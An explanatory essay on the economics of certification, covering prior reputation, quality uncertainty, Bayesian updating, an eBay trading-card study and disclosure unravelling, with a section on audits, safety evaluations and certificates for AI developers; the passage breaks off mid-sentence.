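# When certification helps a firm: prior reputation, uncertainty about quality, and the case of AI developers

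## What a certificate does to beliefs about a firm

Certification is a third party's statement that a firm, or something the firm makes, meets a standard. In 1894 American fire insurers set up the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, a bureau that tested electrical fittings for a fee and reported on their safety. John Moody began rating bonds in 1909, and the magazine that became *Consumer Reports* graded milk, soap and stockings in its first issue in 1936. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces this history and surveys the economics of certification. Certification has recently spread to AI developers, some of which now let outsiders audit their practices or test their models.

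A certificate changes what customers, lenders, regulators and rivals believe about a firm, and therefore how they treat it, but it does not immediately change the product. So its value to the firm depends on what those people believed beforehand and how firmly they believed it. Economists have built several models of which firms gain. The models reach different conclusions, but most build on two papers from the early 1970s.

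### Buyers who cannot see quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, considers used cars, whose owners know how well they run while buyers know only the average. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to be sold. If the price is 1, owners offer only the cars they value at 1 or less, so average quality is 0.5 and buyers will pay at most 0.75. At a price of 0.75, the better of those cars leave the market, average quality drops to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. At any price, buyers will pay less than the price asked, so no car is sold. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, judged the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

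Akerlof also listed institutions that keep such markets working: guarantees, brand names, restaurant and hotel chains, and licences for doctors and barbers. Each has limits. As Dranove and Jin point out, a driver whose brakes wear out early often cannot tell whether the car was at fault, warranties usually cover little beyond outright failure, and licensing depends more on training and staffing than on results. An outside certifier can bring expertise that buyers lack, pool the experience of many customers, and judge every seller by the same standard.

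The other paper, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), asks how someone with hidden quality could prove it by doing something costly. In the model, an employer cannot tell apart two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to the firm and the other worth 2. Education adds nothing to a worker's output, but each unit costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Only the more productive worker gets the education, because it costs them 0.75 to gain 1, while it would cost the less productive worker 1.5. The employer then finds that the educated workers are the more productive ones and has no reason to change the pay scale. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same result. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which good and bad types act differently, so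 that the action reveals the type. It is possible only if the signal costs the better type less.

Spence's model also has pooling equilibria, which are stable outcomes where all types of worker act alike and education reveals nothing. If the employer thinks that workers without education are an average mix, and requires more education for higher pay than is worth getting, nobody studies and the employer never sees evidence that would correct its beliefs. If the employer thinks that anyone without education must be unproductive, everybody may study, and the requirement persists without distinguishing productive workers from unproductive ones. Even successful signalling can leave the better workers worse off. With equal numbers of each type and no signalling, everyone earns the average of 1.5, whereas the productive worker in the example above keeps only 1.25 after the cost of education.

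### Reputation and uncertainty are different things

An audience usually has some belief about a firm before it sees a certificate. A firm's type is its true quality, which outsiders cannot see directly. In the simplest case, there are only two types, good and bad. The prior is the probability the audience gives to the firm being good before it sees the certification result, and the posterior is the probability it gives afterward.

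Outsiders' prior beliefs about a firm come partly from its track record. Spence distinguished signals, which a person can choose to acquire, from indices, which outsiders can observe but the person cannot alter, and he counted a past service record as an index. A firm's track record is likewise an index, whereas a certificate is a signal because the firm can choose to apply for one.

Two features of the prior matter, and it is easy to run them together. Prior reputation is its level: how good the audience expects the firm to be. Quality uncertainty is its spread: how unsure the audience is, whatever level it expects. The difference shows up most clearly if quality is a score out of 100 instead of a plain good or bad. Take two firms that buyers expect to score 60. One has traded for thirty years, and buyers would be surprised to find it more than a few points off (a standard deviation of 5).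 The other opened last spring, and buyers would not be surprised by 40 or by 80 (a standard deviation of 20). An inspector, whose own readings are off by about 10 points either way, gives both firms an 80. If all these errors follow the usual bell curve, the buyers should move part of the way from 60 to 80, and the fraction they move is

prior variance ÷ (prior variance + variance of the inspector's error).

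For the old firm that is 25 ÷ 125, or a fifth, so buyers now expect 64. For the new firm it is 400 ÷ 500, or four fifths, so buyers now expect 76. The two firms had the same reputation and received the same result, yet the new one gained four times as much from it.

When there are only two types of firm, the level and the spread of beliefs are harder to tell apart, because the prior fixes both. The variance is the prior times one minus the prior. It is largest, at 0.25, when the prior is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 when the prior is 0.9 or 0.1. A firm that nobody has heard of and a firm that most people think is crooked both lack a good reputation, but people are in real doubt only about the first. Advice that "firms with weak reputations should get certified" could apply to either kind of firm.

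### One test, worked through

Suppose 90% of good firms and 30% of bad firms pass a test. The ratio of the two pass rates, here 3, is the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly a pass favours "good" over "bad". Suppose also that the audience sees a thousand firms that look alike to it, and gives each a prior probability of 0.5 of being good.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good firms | 450 | 50 | 500 |
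| Bad firms | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| All firms | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Share that are good | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, amounts to reading down a column. Of the 600 firms that pass, 450 are good, so a pass takes the audience from 0.5 to 0.75. Of the 400 that fail, 50 are good, so a failure takes it down to 0.125. Written out, the calculation for a pass is

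(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75.

Using odds is quicker. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1 by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.75.

A failure lowers the audience's belief by 0.375, from 0.5 to 0.125, while a pass raises it by only 0.25, to 0.75. But the firm passes with probability 0.6 and fails with probability 0.4, so the average posterior is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the same as the prior.

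Averaged across all the firms, the posteriors equal the prior because the firms that pass and the firms that fail together make up the original thousand, 500 of which were good before the test. A tougher or sloppier test would change how far apart the two posteriors are, but not their average. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call beliefs that satisfy this condition "Bayes plausible" and prove that it is the only limit on how a sender of information can change a rational audience's beliefs. Some test could produce any spread of posteriors that averages out to the prior.

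### What the certificate is worth to the firm

Suppose customers pay $100 times the probability they assign to the firm being good. The firm earns $50 before the test. Afterwards it earns $75 if it passes and $12.50 if it fails, and on average it still earns $50. If the firm knows no more about its own quality than its customers do, it gains nothing on average from the test, and any fee leaves it worse off.

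Some sellers are unsure of the quality of their own goods. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) models a market in which neither the seller nor the buyers know the quality of the good until the certifier reports. It mentions American municipalities as sellers that know only imperfectly how their own bonds compare with others. An AI company that has never checked its model for a particular danger is similarly uncertain about that danger.

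The result depends on several conditions, and much of the disagreement about who gains from certification is about which of them fails. One condition is that payment rises in a straight line with belief. If payment rises quickly at first and then levels off, testing hurts the firm on average. If payment follows the square root of belief, for example, the firm would earn about $71 untested and an average of about $66 tested. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* restates the general point that no experiment helps the sender when everyone shares a prior and the sender's payoff has this shape. If payment curves the other way, or jumps once belief crosses some threshold, an uninformed firm can profit from a test. The paper is mainly about parties who start from different probabilities, and in that case too the firm may expect a test to change its average payment.

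For the expected gain to be zero, the firm must also know no more about its quality than its audience does. A firm that knows it is good expects to pass nine times in ten, so it expects an average posterior of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69. A firm that knows it is bad expects about 0.31. At $100 per unit of belief, the good firm expects to gain about $19 from the test and the bad firm expects to lose the same amount. The average across both kinds of firm is still zero.

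The last condition is how customers treat a firm that does not take the test. So far, their belief about such a firm has stayed at 0.5. Suppose instead that they expect every firm to take the test and treat a firm without a certificate as one that failed, so that it earns $12.50. The test still yields $50 on average, so even an uninformed firm would pay up to $37.50 to take it. Asseyer and Weksler derive the same rule for a seller who would always rather sell than keep the good. When all such sellers certify, each will pay up to the gap between what buyers expect on average and what they would believe after the worst possible result. When fewer sellers certify, buyers are less suspicious of an uncertified good, and its price is higher.

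The value of a certificate therefore depends on four things: how far the result changes the audience's belief, how much money that change brings the firm, what the audience would have concluded if the firm had stayed silent, and the fee. In the example with suspicious customers, the result does not change belief on average, and all of the value comes from avoiding the penalty for silence.

### Signalling and disclosure

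Certification can inform an audience through its result or through the firm's decision to apply. Daughety and Reinganum (2008), in *Communicating quality*, call the first route disclosure, a credible direct claim about quality such as an independent audit with a public finding. The second is signalling, in which buyers can infer quality from an action such as charging a high price or applying for a certificate.

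Under pure disclosure, a law makes every firm take the test above and publish the result, so taking the test reveals nothing by itself. Suppose instead that firms choose whether to apply, may retake the test as often as they like, and publish only a pass. Customers pay $100 to a certified firm and nothing to an uncertified one, and each attempt costs $50. A good firm needs 1.1 attempts on average and spends about $56 to earn the $100. A bad firm needs 3.3 attempts and would spend about $167, so it doesn't apply. Spence's condition holds because the certificate costs the good firm a third as much as it costs the bad one. Customers could identify the good firms from the list of applicants alone, before any testing. Any fee between $30 and $90 has this effect. At $10, bad firms also apply and retake the test until they pass, so every firm is certified and the audience's probability that a certified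 firm is good returns to 0.5.

Daughety and Reinganum treat the two routes as substitutes. In their model, better products cost more to make, so a firm can reveal high quality by charging a high price. But the better the product, the further the firm must raise its price above the most profitable level to be believed. Paying a third party to verify quality avoids that distortion. At moderate verification costs, the firms with the best products pay for disclosure and the others reveal their quality through price. The firm with the worst product never pays for verification, however cheap, because it has no higher quality to reveal.

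The effect of a certificate also depends on who orders it. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) compares two markets that differ only in whether the seller or the buyer can hire the certifier. When sellers hire the certifier, only those with high quality apply, so buyers learn something even from a missing certificate. When buyers do, a missing certificate means only that the buyer did not order an inspection, and beliefs don't change. Buyers want an inspection most when they are least sure of quality, which means their demand depends mainly on uncertainty about quality, not on the level of the firm's reputation.

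### Audits, evaluations and certificates for AI developers

Akerlof's problem is especially severe for AI developers. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) distinguish qualities that outsiders can detect only after many observations, such as bias, from qualities they cannot detect without inside information, such as a system's security and the extent of its testing. Customers can learn which restaurants are good by going back to them, but they learn very little about an AI system's security or testing by using it repeatedly.

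Audits, safety evaluations and certificates are three kinds of outside check on these qualities. In an audit, an assessor examines a developer's records, controls or conduct against stated criteria and reports whether the developer meets them. In a safety evaluation, testers probe a particular model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or try to break its safeguards, and report what they find. A certificate is a formal statement that a system, a process or the company itself meets a written standard. An audit or evaluation can serve as certification only if outsiders learn the result, because a confidential report does not change their beliefs.

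Any of the three can be wrong in two ways. Cihon and colleagues describe false positives, where an applicant gets the certificate without meeting the criteria, and false negatives, where an applicant meets the criteria but is refused. In the running example, these are the 30% of bad firms that pass and the 10% of good firms that fail. Nobody has measured the equivalent rates for most checks on AI developers, so an audience has to judge the inspector as well as the firm.

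## The view that certification is worth most to firms with little reputation

On this view, certification and reputation are substitutes. Each gives outsiders a reason to believe that a firm is good, so the more a firm has of one, the less it gains from the other. An inspector's report adds little for a firm with thirty years of satisfied customers but a lot for one that opened last spring, so if both pay the same fee, the new firm gets more for its money.

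Arithmetic and market data support the view. The arithmetic also limits it, because certification helps firms that people are unsure about much more than firms that people already distrust.

### How much a pass adds

Write p for the prior and L for the likelihood ratio. A pass multiplies the odds that the firm is good, p ÷ (1 − p), by L. Converting the new odds back into a probability gives a posterior of

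pL ÷ (1 + p(L − 1)),

and subtracting the prior leaves the gain in belief:

p(1 − p)(L − 1) ÷ (1 + p(L − 1)).

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the audience's belief. It is zero when the audience is certain that the firm is good or certain that it is bad, so a pass adds nothing in either case. The denominator rises with p, which reduces the gain more for well-regarded firms than for poorly regarded ones. The gain is therefore largest at a prior below 0.5.

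To find the peak, set the slope of the gain to zero. That gives (L − 1)p² + 2p − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + √L).

At this prior, a firm's odds of being good are 1 to √L, and a pass raises them to √L to 1. In the running example L is 3, so the peak is at a prior of 0.37, and a pass raises belief to 0.63.

The table below applies the test from the running example at several priors. The last column assumes that customers pay $100 multiplied by their belief that the firm is good, and that the firm already knows it is good, so it expects to pass nine times in ten.

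| Prior | Gain in belief from a pass | Loss in belief from a failure | Average gain to a good firm, before the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 | $7 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 | $13 |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 | $19 |
| 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.29 | $21 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | $19 |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.44 | $7 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.34 | $2 |

The top and bottom rows support the view. A firm with a prior of 0.9 can gain 0.06 or lose 0.34, while a firm with a prior of 0.1 can gain 0.15 or lose 0.08. Among firms that know they are good, the one at 0.1 gains about five times as much on average as the one at 0.9. With a fee of $10, the good firm at 0.1 would apply and the good firm at 0.9 would not.

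But the fee would also deter a good firm with a prior of 0.05. Customers are so sure this firm is bad that they mostly attribute a pass to luck, since three in ten bad firms pass. The firms that gain most from the running test have a prior of about a third, which is a mediocre reputation rather than a terrible one.

The better the test, the lower the prior at which a firm gains most from passing. If good firms were nine times as likely to pass as bad ones, a firm with a prior of 0.25 would gain most. With a likelihood ratio of 100, it would be a firm at 0.09, which a pass would lift to 0.91. If no bad firm could ever pass, the gain would be 1 − p, and the least trusted firm would gain most. The claim that certification favours the firms with the worst reputations therefore depends on how much customers trust the inspector, because those who doubt the inspector will not let a certificate overturn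 a strong suspicion.

### How a track record crowds out a certificate

The effect of a track record is easier to see when quality is a score out of 100. In the earlier example of the old firm and the new one, buyers moved further towards the inspector's reading when they were less sure of the firm. They weight their own expectation and the inspector's reading each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance.

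A track record makes the public's prior estimate of a firm's quality more precise. Suppose each sale by the new firm in that example gives the public one more reading of its quality, with an error of about 30 points either way, compared with about 10 for the inspector. One inspection then adds as much precision as nine sales, since 30² ÷ 10² is 9.

Buyers learn a great deal from a new firm's first nine sales but hardly anything from nine more by a firm that has already made a hundred. They put a weight of 0.8 on the inspector's reading before the firm has made any sales, 0.42 after ten sales and 0.08 after a hundred. If the average reading so far is still 60 and the inspector reports 80, the expected score rises by 16 points for the new firm, by about 8 for the firm with ten sales, and by less than 2 for the firm with a hundred. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*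 (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2014) models the badge that eBay gives its top-rated sellers and reaches the same result, that the badge matters less to a good seller as buyers' feedback accumulates.

Buyers give bad readings the same weight as good ones. If the inspector reports 40, their estimate of the new firm drops to 44, while their estimate of the firm with a hundred sales stays above 58. A new firm that knows no more about its quality than its customers do gains nothing on average from certification, however uncertain they are. A firm can expect to gain when it knows that buyers underrate it. If its true score is 80, its expected gain is the weight buyers put on the inspector's reading times the difference between 80 and the score they expected.

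A firm can have "little reputation" because buyers know little about it or because its record is bad, and certification helps these two kinds of firm by different amounts. Buyers might expect a quality score of 60 from a firm they know nothing about, with a standard deviation of 20, and 40 from a firm that has disappointed them for years, with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose both firms have improved and now deserve an 80. The unknown firm can expect to gain 16 points from an inspection, because buyers put a weight of 0.8 on the new evidence. The firm with the bad record is underrated by twice as much but can expect to gain only 8, because buyers put a weight of just 0.2 on the new evidence. The view therefore holds well for firms with little record but is much weaker for firms with a bad record, unless buyers have some reason to think the old record no longer applies, such as a change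 of owner.

### Buyers with a cut-off

Many buyers make a yes-or-no decision instead of paying in proportion to their confidence in a firm. A procurement office either puts a supplier on its approved list or leaves it off, just as a regulator either grants a permit or refuses it. Suppose buyers purchase only when they think a firm has at least a 0.7 probability of being good.

Suppose also that the firm takes the test in the running example without knowing its own quality, and that everyone learns the result. It is plausible that a firm would commit to a test before knowing how it will do. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg, 2021) argues that products vary between batches and over time, so a firm choosing its testing procedure cannot know how each item will turn out.

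Passing raises a firm from p to 3p ÷ (1 + 2p), which is at least 0.7 only if p is at least 0.44. Failing lowers it to p ÷ (7 − 6p), which is at least 0.7 only if p is at least 0.94. The firm passes with probability 0.3 + 0.6p.

| Prior | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.44 | Never sells | Never sells |
| 0.50 | Never sells | Sells 60% of the time |
| 0.69 | Never sells | Sells 71% of the time |
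| 0.80 | Always sells | Sells 78% of the time |
| 0.90 | Always sells | Sells 84% of the time |
| Above 0.94 | Always sells | Always sells |

In this example, the least trusted firms gain nothing from certification. Passing the test raises a firm with a prior of 0.4 only to 0.67, and buyers still turn it away. The test helps only firms with priors between about 0.44 and 0.7, and it helps those just below 0.7 most because they are the most likely to pass.

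A firm with a reputation of 0.8 loses by taking the test, because its chance of a sale falls from 100% to 78%. Even if it knows that it is good, it will fail one time in ten and lose a buyer it already had. If the test is optional and buyers infer nothing from a firm's decision to skip it, this firm should skip it. This is part of the reasoning behind countersignalling, in which firms with strong records don't send a signal that middling firms do.

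Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, under a shared prior, someone can gain from commissioning public evidence if the audience would not already do what that person wants and a small change in its belief would not alter what it does. Bad news then does no harm, and good news sometimes wins the audience over. In their example, a judge thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and convicts if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report whatever it finds. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent three times in seven. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

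A firm that could design its own test would do the same, passing every good firm and just enough bad ones to bring the posterior after a pass down to exactly 0.7. Its chance of passing would then be p ÷ 0.7. For a firm with a prior of 0.5, that is 71%, compared with 60% on the test in the running example.

A firm with a prior of 0.1 can also gain this way, but only if it takes a much harder test. Its prior odds are 1 to 9 and it needs posterior odds of 7 to 3, so it needs a likelihood ratio of 21. Even with the test design that is best for the firm, at most about one bad firm in twenty can pass, and the firm's own chance of passing is 14%. When buyers have a cut-off, a lenient certificate is useful to firms just short of it, but a firm with a poor reputation needs a very strict one.

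### Sellers who can vouch for themselves

In these examples a firm either takes a test or says nothing. Real firms can also make free claims about their own products, and a firm's reputation affects whether buyers believe them. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (Kido and Ohtsubo, 2026) adds this third option to a model of the market for Pokémon trading cards on eBay. A card's price depends heavily on its condition, which buyers cannot check from a listing. A seller can pay a professional grader to certify the card, write something like "near mint" in the listing's title for free, or make no claim.

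In the model, a card is either good, and worth V to a buyer, or bad, and worth nothing. The seller knows which, but buyers start with a probability of 0.3 that any card is good, whoever is selling it. Grading costs the seller 0.2 and bad cards never pass, so a graded card sells for V. An ungraded card sells for 0.3V if the seller makes no claim about it. If the seller claims it is good, which costs nothing, it sells for V times the probability that buyers give to the claim being true. If the claim is false, the buyer finds out and leaves bad feedback, which costs the seller 0.5ρ in future business, where ρ is the seller's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1.

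Reputation here measures how much the seller would lose by lying, so it works like a deposit that the seller forfeits if a buyer catches the lie. Unlike reputation in the running example, it doesn't affect how likely buyers think the card is to be good before they read the listing.

Consider the owner of a bad card. Silence earns 0.3V. A lie that buyers believe earns V − 0.5ρ. Silence pays better when

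V < φρ ÷ (1 − π),

where π is the prior probability that a card is good and φ is the size of the penalty. With the numbers above, this comes to V < 0.714ρ. Below that value nobody lies, buyers believe every free claim, and the owner of a good card has no reason to pay a grader.

On more valuable cards, some owners of bad cards lie. They would all lie if buyers believed every claim, and none would if buyers believed no claims. In equilibrium, they lie just often enough that buyers' doubts make lying and staying silent earn the same. If b is the probability that buyers assign to a claim being true, then bV − 0.5ρ = 0.3V, so b = 0.3 + 0.5ρ ÷ V. The owner of a good card who makes the claim therefore earns bV = 0.3V + 0.5ρ.

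Grading earns that owner V − 0.2. It beats the discounted claim when

V > (φρ + c) ÷ (1 − π),

where c is the grader's fee. With these numbers, the condition is V > 0.714ρ + 0.286. The extra 0.286 is c ÷ (1 − π), the lowest value at which grading beats silence, and it is the same for every seller.

Values are in the same units as the grading fee, so a good card with a value of 0.6 is worth three times the fee. The two boundaries divide the market differently for sellers with low and high reputations.

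| | Reputation 0.2 | Reputation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers fully believe a free claim | Cards worth up to 0.14 | Cards worth up to 0.57 |
| Buyers partly believe a free claim | 0.14 to 0.43 | 0.57 to 0.86 |
| Owners of good cards pay for grading | Above 0.43 | Above 0.86 |

Two sellers each have a good card worth 0.6. The seller with a reputation of 0.2 has the card graded and keeps 0.4 after the fee. Without a grader, that seller could only claim that the card was good. Buyers would think the claim had a 0.47 probability of being true, because about half the owners of bad cards in the same position would lie, and the seller would earn 0.28. The seller with a reputation of 0.8 makes the free claim instead. Buyers think it has a 0.97 probability of being true, so this seller earns 0.58, compared with 0.4 from grading.

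For cards above the first boundary, the advantage of grading over a free claim is 0.7V − 0.2 − 0.5ρ. Each extra 0.1 of reputation lowers this advantage by 0.05, across the whole range of reputations. The advantage no longer peaks at middling reputations, as it did in the running example, partly because the grader never passes a bad card, so buyers have no reason to attribute a pass to luck even when they don't know the seller. This is the strongest form of the substitution argument, and it depends on a perfect grader.

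The view also depends on how buyers interpret an unexpected claim. For any card worth more than 0.286, the model has another stable outcome in which buyers ignore free claims and all owners of good cards pay for grading, including those with excellent reputations. Kido and Ohtsubo exclude that outcome below the grading boundary with a standard rule called the D1 criterion, under which buyers attribute a surprising action to the type of seller that would gain from it under the wider range of buyer reactions. For a card worth 0.6 and a seller with a reputation of 0.8, an honest claim is profitable if buyers think the probability that it is true is above 0.67, while a lie is profitable only above 0.97. Buyers should therefore credit the claim to an honest seller, who then stops paying the grader. A weaker rule, the intuitive criterion, would not exclude the outcome for this card. A seller with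 a good reputation may therefore be unable to stop certifying in a market where everyone certifies, unless buyers reason in this fairly demanding way.

The result also depends on the assumption that buyers always catch a lie. Kido and Ohtsubo note that if buyers catch only some lies, the highest value at which they fully trust a free claim falls in proportion. If they caught one lie in ten, the seller with a reputation of 0.8 would have full trust only for cards worth up to 0.06, and would pay to grade good cards worth more than 0.34. The seller with a reputation of 0.2 would start grading at 0.30, almost the same value. A good reputation can therefore replace a certificate only where customers eventually find out the truth. Cihon and colleagues count an AI developer's internal security among the things that outsiders cannot detect without inside information, so on this model a well-regarded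 developer would need a certificate of its security nearly as much as an unknown one.

### Nearly a million Pokémon cards

Kido and Ohtsubo compared the model with 960,029 fixed-price listings from 60,386 sellers, posted on eBay's American site between June and December 2025. They built a reputation score for each seller from the two figures eBay displays, the percentage of positive ratings and the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones. They took each card's market price from a price-tracking service. They counted a listing as certified if it carried a grade of 7 or higher out of 10 from Professional Sports Authenticator, the largest grader of these cards, and as self-graded if its title contained words such as "gem mint" or "near mint". Sellers certified about 4% of the listings, graded 33% themselves and made no claim for the other 63%.

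Sellers' choices roughly matched the model's predictions. Among the fifth of listings with the lowest seller reputations, 5.6% were certified and 28.7% self-graded, compared with 2.2% and 35.4% among the fifth with the highest. Certification was most common for expensive cards from sellers with low reputations. Sellers with better reputations switched from self-grading to certification at higher prices. One extra point on the reputation score, a little less than a standard deviation, raised the switching price by about 27%.

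However, the value of the card made far more difference than the seller's reputation. The share of listings that were certified rose from 0.3% for the cheapest fifth of cards to 12.2% for the most expensive fifth, a fortyfold difference, compared with a factor of about two and a half for reputation. This does not contradict the model, in which both matter, but a seller's lack of reputation is a weak guide to whether they will pay for a certificate, and the price of the item is a better one.

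The model also predicts that, between the two boundaries, reputation raises the price of self-graded cards, because buyers believe a free claim more when the seller has more to lose. Reputation should not affect the price of certified cards, because buyers trust the grader and don't need to trust the seller.

Only 13.7% of the listings ended in a sale, and the cards that sold may have differed from those that did not. Kido and Ohtsubo therefore estimated the seller's choice of claim, the asking price and the chance of a sale together, and used the results to simulate the prices of sold cards. Relative to the market price of a card in that category, one extra point of reputation raised the price of self-graded cards by nearly 8% (+0.074 in logarithms) and lowered the price of certified cards by about 7% (−0.071).

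The positive figure fits the model, but the negative one does not, since the model has no way for a good reputation to lower the price of a certified card. Kido and Ohtsubo acknowledge this and suggest that sellers with high reputations price certified cards lower to sell more of them. In their data, these sellers earned less over the market price on each certified card sold but were more likely to make a sale, while sellers with low reputations sold few certified cards at high margins. Kido and Ohtsubo multiplied margin by the chance of a sale and judged the result similar across reputation levels, although in their supplementary analysis it rises and then falls as reputation increases. They interpret the pattern as evidence of substitution, since a seller whom buyers already trust gets a smaller premium from grading.

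The data are consistent with that interpretation but don't establish it. A seller's feedback score is largely a count of past sales, so the sellers with the highest scores are mostly large dealers, who may price certified cards for quick turnover for reasons unrelated to trust. The size of the effect also depends on the method. When Kido and Ohtsubo ran simpler regressions on sold cards alone, they found +0.034 for self-grading and −0.179 for certification. These have the same signs as the simulated figures, but the self-grading figure is about half as large and the certification figure is more than twice as large.

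A bigger difficulty is that the data are a cross-section of sellers at one time. Sellers decide which cards to send to the grader, and presumably send the ones they expect to do well. The listings don't show what the same card would have sold for from the same seller without a certificate. Kido and Ohtsubo acknowledge that separating the causes would take some outside change that gave or denied sellers access to certification. They also study only one market, where the grader is old and widely trusted. Buyers may not give a new kind of certificate the near-perfect credibility that the model assumes.

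### Using certificates to build a reputation

The analysis so far has treated each sale separately. A certificate might be worth more to an unknown firm than its effect on any single sale if it helps the firm become known. Kido and Ohtsubo extend their model to repeated sales to see whether it does.

A seller now offers a long series of cards, of which 30% are good. Each sale of a good card raises the seller's reputation by a small amount, and each lie about a bad card lowers it by the same amount. Selling a bad card without a claim leaves it unchanged. In each sale the seller is honest or lies depending on which is more profitable, and lying is more profitable for a seller with little reputation to lose.

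Suppose first that there is no grader, and that a good card is worth 0.5. A seller with a reputation of 0.1 will lie about 64% of bad cards. In every hundred cards, 30 good ones raise the seller's reputation and 45 lies lower it. As it falls, lying becomes more attractive, and the reputation sinks to zero and stays there. At a reputation of 0.2, the 30 good cards and 30 lies cancel out. At 0.3 there are only 20 lies in every hundred cards, and reputation grows until lying stops. Newcomers start below 0.2, in what Kido and Ohtsubo call a low-trust trap, even if some of their cards are good.

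If a grader now offers certification for 0.2, a seller with a reputation below 0.3 pays to certify the good cards. Buyers no longer believe uncertified claims from such a seller, so the seller gains nothing by lying about the bad cards and says nothing about them. In every hundred cards, 30 raise the seller's reputation and none lower it. Once the seller's reputation reaches 0.3, buyers trust the seller's own word enough that certification isn't worth the fee. The seller then starts lying again, about 20 times per hundred cards, but the seller's reputation keeps growing and the lies stop at 0.7.

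A certificate is therefore worth more to a newcomer than its effect on any single sale. Certification and reputation are substitutes at any one time but complements over a seller's career, because the certificate helps the seller build the reputation that later lets it give the certificate up.

Certification gets a seller fully out of the trap only if a good card is worth more than twice the grading fee. If a card is worth 0.35 and the fee is 0.2, the seller stops certifying at a reputation of 0.09, and the lies that follow outnumber the good cards. The seller's reputation then falls back to 0.09 and goes no further. At the same fee, a seller whose cards are worth less than 0.286 never finds grading worthwhile, and the trap is as deep as it was without a grader. If the fee is large compared with what a small firm sells, certification will not get the firms that most need it out of the trap.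 The trap exists only if fewer than half of the cards are good.

The model also assumes that a seller earns as much reputation from selling a certified card as from selling one on its own word. But a buyer who is satisfied with a certified card might credit the grader and learn nothing about the seller. The newcomer could then keep paying for certificates without ever building a reputation that could replace them.

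No one has yet tested whether sellers escape the trap this way. Kido and Ohtsubo describe the escape as a prediction, and their data show each seller at only one stage, so they cannot tell whether anyone has followed this path. The sellers in the sample posted about 16 listings each on average, so the smooth growth in the model is a simplification. *Certification, Reputation and Entry* found that more sellers entered after eBay made its badge harder to earn, which suggests that the design of a certificate affects who tries to enter a market. Testing the trap would take records of individual sellers over several years, to see whether they pay for grading at the start and drop it as their feedback accumulates.

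## The view that firms certify because silence looks bad

In the model of the Pokémon card market, a seller who says nothing about a card still gets the price of an average one. But if the owners of good cards usually grade them or vouch for them, the remaining cards are worse than average, and buyers who realize this will pay less. Firms may therefore certify mainly to keep buyers from concluding that their quality is below average, as the suspicious customers in the running example concluded about untested firms.

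### How silence unravels

Suppose five firms make products worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20. Each firm knows what its product is worth and can prove it for free, while buyers know the five values but not which firm makes which product. If no firm offers proof, buyers pay the average of $60. The $100 firm therefore gains by proving its quality, and the remaining products are then worth $50 on average. Next the $80 firm discloses, and the average falls to $40. The $60 firm follows, which lowers it to $30, and then the $40 firm, which lowers it to $20. The last firm gets $20 whether it discloses or not. Economists call this unravelling. The two worst firms end up with less than they earned when everyone was silent, but they can't prevent it, because each of the others gained by disclosing.

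Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, makes the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller can say nothing or state a minimum below the true number, but cannot lie. If the label gives no number, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, so the seller may as well print the true number. The argument doesn't depend on competition or repeat business. Grossman's seller is a monopolist whose customers each buy only once, which gives it the strongest motive to mislead them.

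Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. Buyers respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". They assume that whatever the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as it could be, so his best strategy is to reveal everything relevant.

Both arguments assume that disclosure is free and always truthful, and that buyers know the seller has the information. If so, a law that requires disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. Grossman points out that these assumptions do not always hold. A doctor can easily state where he trained and how many malpractice suits he faces, but a patient might need four years of medical school to understand his contribution to the study of ulcers.

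### What a fee changes

Certifiers charge for their work. Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) study sellers who must pay to disclose. In Asseyer and Weksler's summary of Verrecchia's result, the cost makes the unravelling incomplete, because sellers of fairly low quality choose to stay silent.

A simple example shows the quality below which firms don't certify. Suppose firms' quality, measured by what buyers would pay for it, is spread evenly between m − d and m + d. The average, m, is their prior reputation, and d measures uncertainty about quality. Each firm knows its own quality and can pay a fee c for a certificate that reveals it exactly. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

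If every firm above some quality x certifies, the silent firms lie evenly between m − d and x, and buyers pay the midpoint for their products. The firm exactly at x earns the same either way, so

x − c = (m − d + x) ÷ 2,

which gives x = m − d + 2c. The share of firms above that point is

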